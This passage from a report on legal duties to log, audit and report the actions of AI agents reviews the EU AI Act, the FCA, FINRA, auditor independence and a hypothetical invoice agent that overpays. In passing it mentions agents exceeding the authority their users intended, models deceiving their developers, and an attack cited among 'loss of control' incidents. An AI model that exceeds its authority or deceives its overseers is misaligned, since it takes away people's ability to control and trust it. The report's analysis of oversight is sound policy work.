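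OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to talk to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI still has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than the one METR had proposed in October. The new terms are a real improvement on the six days in the summer, but they still let assessors see less than an employee can, so they don't fulfill Altman's promise.

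California may obtain more information through its lawsuit against OpenAI, filed in November. A party to a lawsuit can ask the court to order the other side to hand over relevant records, including internal messages, which none of the assessors can do. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". OpenAI can contest these allegations.

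## Legal duties to log, audit and report, as of December 2026

The investigators who read OpenAI's transcripts saw only what the company agreed to show them. Some laws give regulators, auditors or injured people a right to a company's records, but most of these laws are older than AI agents. The main law written for AI, the European Union's AI Act, entered into force in August 2024 and requires logs, human oversight and incident reports for high-risk AI systems. In July 2026, days before most of those duties were due to begin, the EU postponed them.

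### Which agents are high-risk in the EU

The Act classifies an AI system by its use, so an agent's autonomy doesn't by itself determine whether it is high-risk. Annex III lists high-risk uses, and National Law Review gives employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples. Annex I covers AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws, such as medical devices. An agent that ranks job applicants is therefore high-risk even if a person confirms every ranking, but an unsupervised agent that pays suppliers is not.

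A system with an Annex III use can be exempt from the duties if it performs only a narrow procedural task, such as sorting applications by date, and does not profile people. The provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, decides for itself whether the system is exempt and must document that decision.

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties when it took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and on 2 August 2028 for Annex I products, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*. A system already on the market by the relevant date generally stays exempt until its design changes significantly. A bank that buys a lending agent in November 2027 could therefore use it for some time without these rules applying.

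Late technical standards were one of the main reasons for the delay. A provider that follows an official European standard can presume that it meets the matching part of the Act, but the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed their original deadlines. In March 2026 Sharif wrote that no standard existed for how agents should log their activities. The Act as adopted does not require logs to conform to recognised standards, so providers may design their own, at the risk that a regulator later finds them inadequate. Sharif's draft claims that Article 12(2) contains such a requirement, but that wording comes from the European Commission's 2021 proposal.

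### What a high-risk agent has to record

Suppose a bank uses an agent to decide on personal loans. The agent reads each application, fetches the applicant's credit record and approves or refuses the loan. Credit assessment is an Annex III use, so under Article 12 the agent must be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* reproduces the three purposes that the log has to serve:

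- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk, or in which someone has substantially modified it
- helping the provider to monitor the system after selling it
- helping the deployer, here the bank, to monitor the system in use

The article does not list the fields that a lending agent's log must contain, so the log might show that somebody approved a loan without showing who. But logs for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, must include the times of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result.

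*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are not enough to comply when people and AI share high-risk work. The paper attributes many serious failures to confusion about roles, delegation and oversight, which such logs miss. The third purpose in Article 12 supports this reading, because a bank can hardly monitor an agent's use without knowing whether anyone carried out the planned oversight. But Article 12 concerns what the AI system can record, and a provider could reply that it does not cover a manager's sign-off in another program. No court has ruled on this because the duty has not yet taken effect.

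Articles 19 and 26 require the provider and the deployer to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law requires otherwise. Banks keep the logs with the records that financial services law requires. National authorities can demand the provider's logs with a reasoned request, and deployers must cooperate with those authorities. An applicant who is refused a loan has a right to an explanation of the agent's role in the decision, but the Act gives her no general right to read the log.

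### Oversight and serious incidents

Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes being able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The article also mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. It does not require a person to approve every loan. Only remote biometric identification generally needs separate confirmation by two people.

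Under Article 26, the bank must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must also monitor the agent, and if it has reason to think the agent presents a risk, it must suspend use of the agent and inform the provider and the authorities. A bank can meet the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules in EU financial services law. The AI Act may therefore change less at a bank than at a recruitment agency.

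Article 73 requires the provider to report a serious incident to the national authority once it has established a probable link with its system, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must also investigate, and it may not first alter the system in a way that could affect a later search for the cause. This restriction would matter for agents because a hurried change to the model or its instructions can make the original failure impossible to reproduce.

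The definition of a serious incident leaves out many failures. It covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. Suppose the lending agent misreads monthly pay as annual pay and wrongly refuses 300 people. This would probably count as a serious incident if the errors fell mainly on one ethnic group, because the refusals could then be discriminatory. If the errors fell at random, the provider might have nothing to report. If an employee caught the mistake before the letters went out, there would be no serious incident because there would be no harm.

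### Evidence for an injured person

The EU's new Product Liability Directive gives some injured people a way to obtain a manufacturer's records. It covers software, including AI, and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Member states had until that date to write it into national law. Products sold earlier remain under the 1985 directive.

Suppose an agent that manages a home turns off the heating in January and an elderly resident falls ill. If she sues and presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose the relevant evidence it holds. The order must be proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets. If the manufacturer does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise, whereas in the subpostmasters' cases the courts presumed that the computer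 was working.

Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for injury, damage to property that they do not use exclusively for work, or the loss of private data. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, so it would not have helped a subpostmaster with a £24,000 shortfall even if it had applied in Britain.

The manufacturer also only has to disclose evidence at its disposal. A claimant can usually sue for up to ten years after the product reached the market, but the AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months. If the manufacturer deleted a transcript in the seventh month under its normal policy, a court would have to decide whether it had failed to disclose evidence or had none to disclose.

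### What the FCA expects of firms and managers

Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has chosen to apply its existing rules to agents. Those rules require firms to keep orderly records that let the FCA check their compliance. In most investment business, firms must keep these records for at least five years. On 19 October 2026 the FCA published examples of good and poor practice with AI. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026), the examples are 20 short case studies that create no new requirements.

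The examples still show what a supervisor is likely to ask about. National Law Review reports that some firms introduced AI tools before deciding who would deal with problems, so nobody had a clear route for raising concerns or challenging decisions. Others accepted their vendors' assurances without testing them. One firm had to redesign its product when the vendor retired the underlying model. The FCA also wants human oversight to be meaningful rather than a box-ticking exercise.

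The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published on 24 November, sets out expectations for technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. Senior managers must take "reasonable steps" to understand the risks in their areas, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Address AI Agent Risks or Face Action, FCA Warns Financial Firms*. They and the firm remain responsible whether the firm built or bought the agent. A firm should be able to show that it understands how much autonomy its agents have and that it can control them under stress. If a firm breaks existing rules, the FCA can fine it, ban individuals from regulated work or prosecute.

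It can be harder to tell which manager is responsible. Addleshaw Goddard notes that the regulators see no need for a new senior AI role, which in many firms leaves the focus on the chief of operations. But according to Mondaq (2026), the October examples treat it as good practice for each manager to take responsibility for the AI risks in their business area. If an AI lending agent fails, the head of lending and the chief of operations could each hold the other responsible. A firm can prevent this by recording before launch which of them may stop the agent.

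Banks also have to prepare for agents that belong to their customers. The Paypers reports that the FCA wants firms to work out how they will recognise such an agent, what the customer has consented to and what the agent may do, and to consider whether to accept payments from agents. The FCA intends to work with the industry and AI laboratories to develop a framework for agents' identity and delegated authority. Until that framework exists, each bank has to decide what proof it will accept.

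### Reporting near misses

The FCA's plans for incident reporting go further than the AI Act in one respect, by requiring firms to report significant AI failures and near misses. Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data officer, announced this requirement, and Legal 500 quotes her as saying that "near-miss reporting for agentic AI is becoming a national security priority".

Reports of near misses could reveal a pattern that no single firm would notice. Most of Horizon's duplicated cash pouches, for example, had looked like small problems already solved. If ten banks buy the same payment agent and each blocks one strange payment, a regulator that receives all ten reports may find the fault before any bank loses money.

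It is hard to decide which blocked actions a bank should have to report. When harmful actions are rare, most of what the bank's software blocks will be harmless, so if the bank had to report every block, false alarms would overwhelm the regulator. If it had to report only "significant" blocks, it would be judging its own failures and would have a reason to be lenient. A workable rule would probably define reportable blocks by the harm that would have followed, for instance any blocked payment above a fixed sum that the customer had not authorised.

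### FINRA and American brokers

FINRA, which supervises American brokers, also relies on rules written for people. A broker must have a supervisory system reasonably designed to achieve compliance with securities law, and this duty still applies when software does the work. In its 2026 oversight report, FINRA warns that agents may act without a person's approval, exceed the authority their users intended, and take so many steps that the result is hard to trace. It suggests that firms consider how to track agents' actions, restrict what agents can do, and decide where people should be involved. For generative AI in general, it mentions logging prompts and outputs and recording which model version the firm used.

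These suggestions are not binding by themselves, but brokers must keep business records. FINRA can inspect the records that a broker keeps under Rule 17a-4 and require the firm's employees to testify. The older record categories do not fit agents well. If an agent emails a customer about a trade, the broker must keep the email as a business communication. If two of the broker's agents exchange messages before one of them places the trade, it is less clear whether those messages are also communications or just the internal workings of a program. A cautious broker would keep them, because it may need them to show that its supervision was reasonable.

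### Should the law require approval of every action?

None of these regimes requires a person to approve everything an agent does. The argument for such a rule is that firms would know what to do and inspectors could count the approvals.

The approvals might do little to prevent harm, however, since people in Anthropic's test approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. A bank that required an employee to click to approve each of 10,000 actions could satisfy the rule and still catch hardly any mistakes. It could also blame the employee for a mistake it had given her no realistic chance of finding. The FCA warns against relying too much on a person to step in. Mondaq explains that a firm should consider changing the agent or its use if people often have to prevent bad outcomes.

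The objection to flexible duties is that they are hard to enforce. Two firms can disagree in good faith about whether a step was reasonable, and a firm usually learns the regulator's view only after something has gone wrong. To hold a senior manager responsible for a breach in her area, the FCA has to prove that she did not take reasonable steps. A manager with a policy, a committee and signed reviews, similar to the certificates Knight Capital's staff signed, has a good defence even if nobody tested the agent.

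The Market Access Rule suggests a way to combine the two approaches. Each broker chooses its own limit, but software has to block orders above it. An inspector can test whether the block works without deciding how much the broker should trade. A similar rule for payment agents could let a bank set its own threshold for human approval, but require the payment software to enforce it and record who approved each payment and what that person saw. The threshold might still be too high, but an inspector could check whether the software enforced it and kept the required records.

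### Who chooses the auditor

Unlike an inspector, who works for the public, an auditor is usually paid by the company under examination. The law can limit this conflict of interest by deciding who appoints the auditor, what the auditor may see and who reads the result. British company law does this for financial accounts. Shareholders normally appoint the auditor, and the company pays. The auditor may see the company's books at any time and can require employees to answer questions. Knowingly misleading the auditor is a crime. The auditor reports to the shareholders, and the public can usually read the report in the company's filed accounts. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires a committee of independent directors to choose a listed company's auditor.

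The laboratories that build the most capable models have worked under looser arrangements. OpenAI selected its outside assessors and negotiated their access. Three American measures may change this:

- **Illinois SB 315** provides for annual independent audits of frontier developers, the companies that build these models, from 2028. It makes an audit a legal duty instead of a favour, which is the most important change. But an auditor whom the developer selects and pays each year still has a reason to avoid a harsh report, and there will be no Illinois audits to judge before 2028.
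- **California's registry of AI auditors** deals with the auditors themselves. A register can tell a developer or a regulator who offers audits and give people somewhere to complain about a bad one. It does not by itself open any developer's records or publish any findings.
- **The White House accord** of 29 September 2026 is voluntary. The Associated Press (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, describes an agreement between President Trump and leading AI companies. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of the board. Since nobody can enforce it in court, the auditor sees only what the company allows, and a company can keep an unfavourable finding to itself unless another law requires disclosure.

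A 2025 California law, SB 53, requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The public gets only an anonymised annual summary. The definition of a critical safety incident depends mostly on death or injury, though it includes some cases in which a model deceives its developer. An attack like the one on Hugging Face, which injured nobody, may not qualify.

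The EU has the strongest formal power of access. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose AI model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, and fine a developer that refuses. The developer does not choose the experts or decide what they may ask for. The Commission has had these enforcement powers only since August 2026, so they are largely untested. They cover the model and its risks, so an investigator might still need the deployer's records to explain a particular failure.

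### The rules and the invoice agent

Very little of this applies to the company whose agent pays 200 invoices. Paying suppliers is not a high-risk use under the AI Act, even if the company operates in the EU. Using an agent to evaluate its clerks' performance would be high-risk, because Annex III includes monitoring people at work. The Product Liability Directive does not cover the company's financial losses. The FCA does not supervise ordinary trading companies, although it does supervise the company's bank.

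The law that matters most is the Companies Act 2006, which requires every British company to keep records that show and explain its transactions. It applies however the company makes its payments. The periods and the people who can see the records differ from those in the other regimes:

| Law or rules | What must be kept | Minimum period | Who can demand it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Automatic event logs | Six months | National authorities |
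| FCA rules | Orderly records of the firm's business | Five years for most investment business | The FCA |
| US rules for brokers | Specified business records | Three or six years for many of them | The SEC and FINRA |
| UK Companies Act | Records that show and explain transactions | Three years for a private company, six for a public one | The company's officers and its auditor |

The company would comply with the Companies Act by keeping the invoice, the bank statement and a correct ledger entry. An auditor could establish from these that the company owed £4,800 and paid £48,000. The Act doesn't specifically require the company to keep the agent's transcript, so nobody may be able to tell why the agent misread the figure, or whether an instruction had dropped out of its working text. Many small companies don't need an audit, so nobody outside the company might ever examine the records.

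Even if the company voluntarily followed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, its log might not name the manager who approved the payment. The log would not show whether she read the invoice, or whether a clerk really phoned the supplier whose bank details had changed. The company could delete the log after six months, perhaps before the overpaid supplier mentioned the extra money.

The company also couldn't find out whether the same agent had misread invoices for other customers. The vendor might know, but outside regulated finance and the high-risk categories, it generally has no duty to collect such reports or tell anyone about them. The problem grows when several vendors' agents handle one purchase. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026) reports that this led some respondents to a study by Britain's digital regulators to ask for traceable logs of agents'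 actions. Until the law requires such logs, the company's best chance is to specify in its contract how long the vendor must keep logs, who may read them, and how soon the vendor must tell customers about a fault another customer has found.
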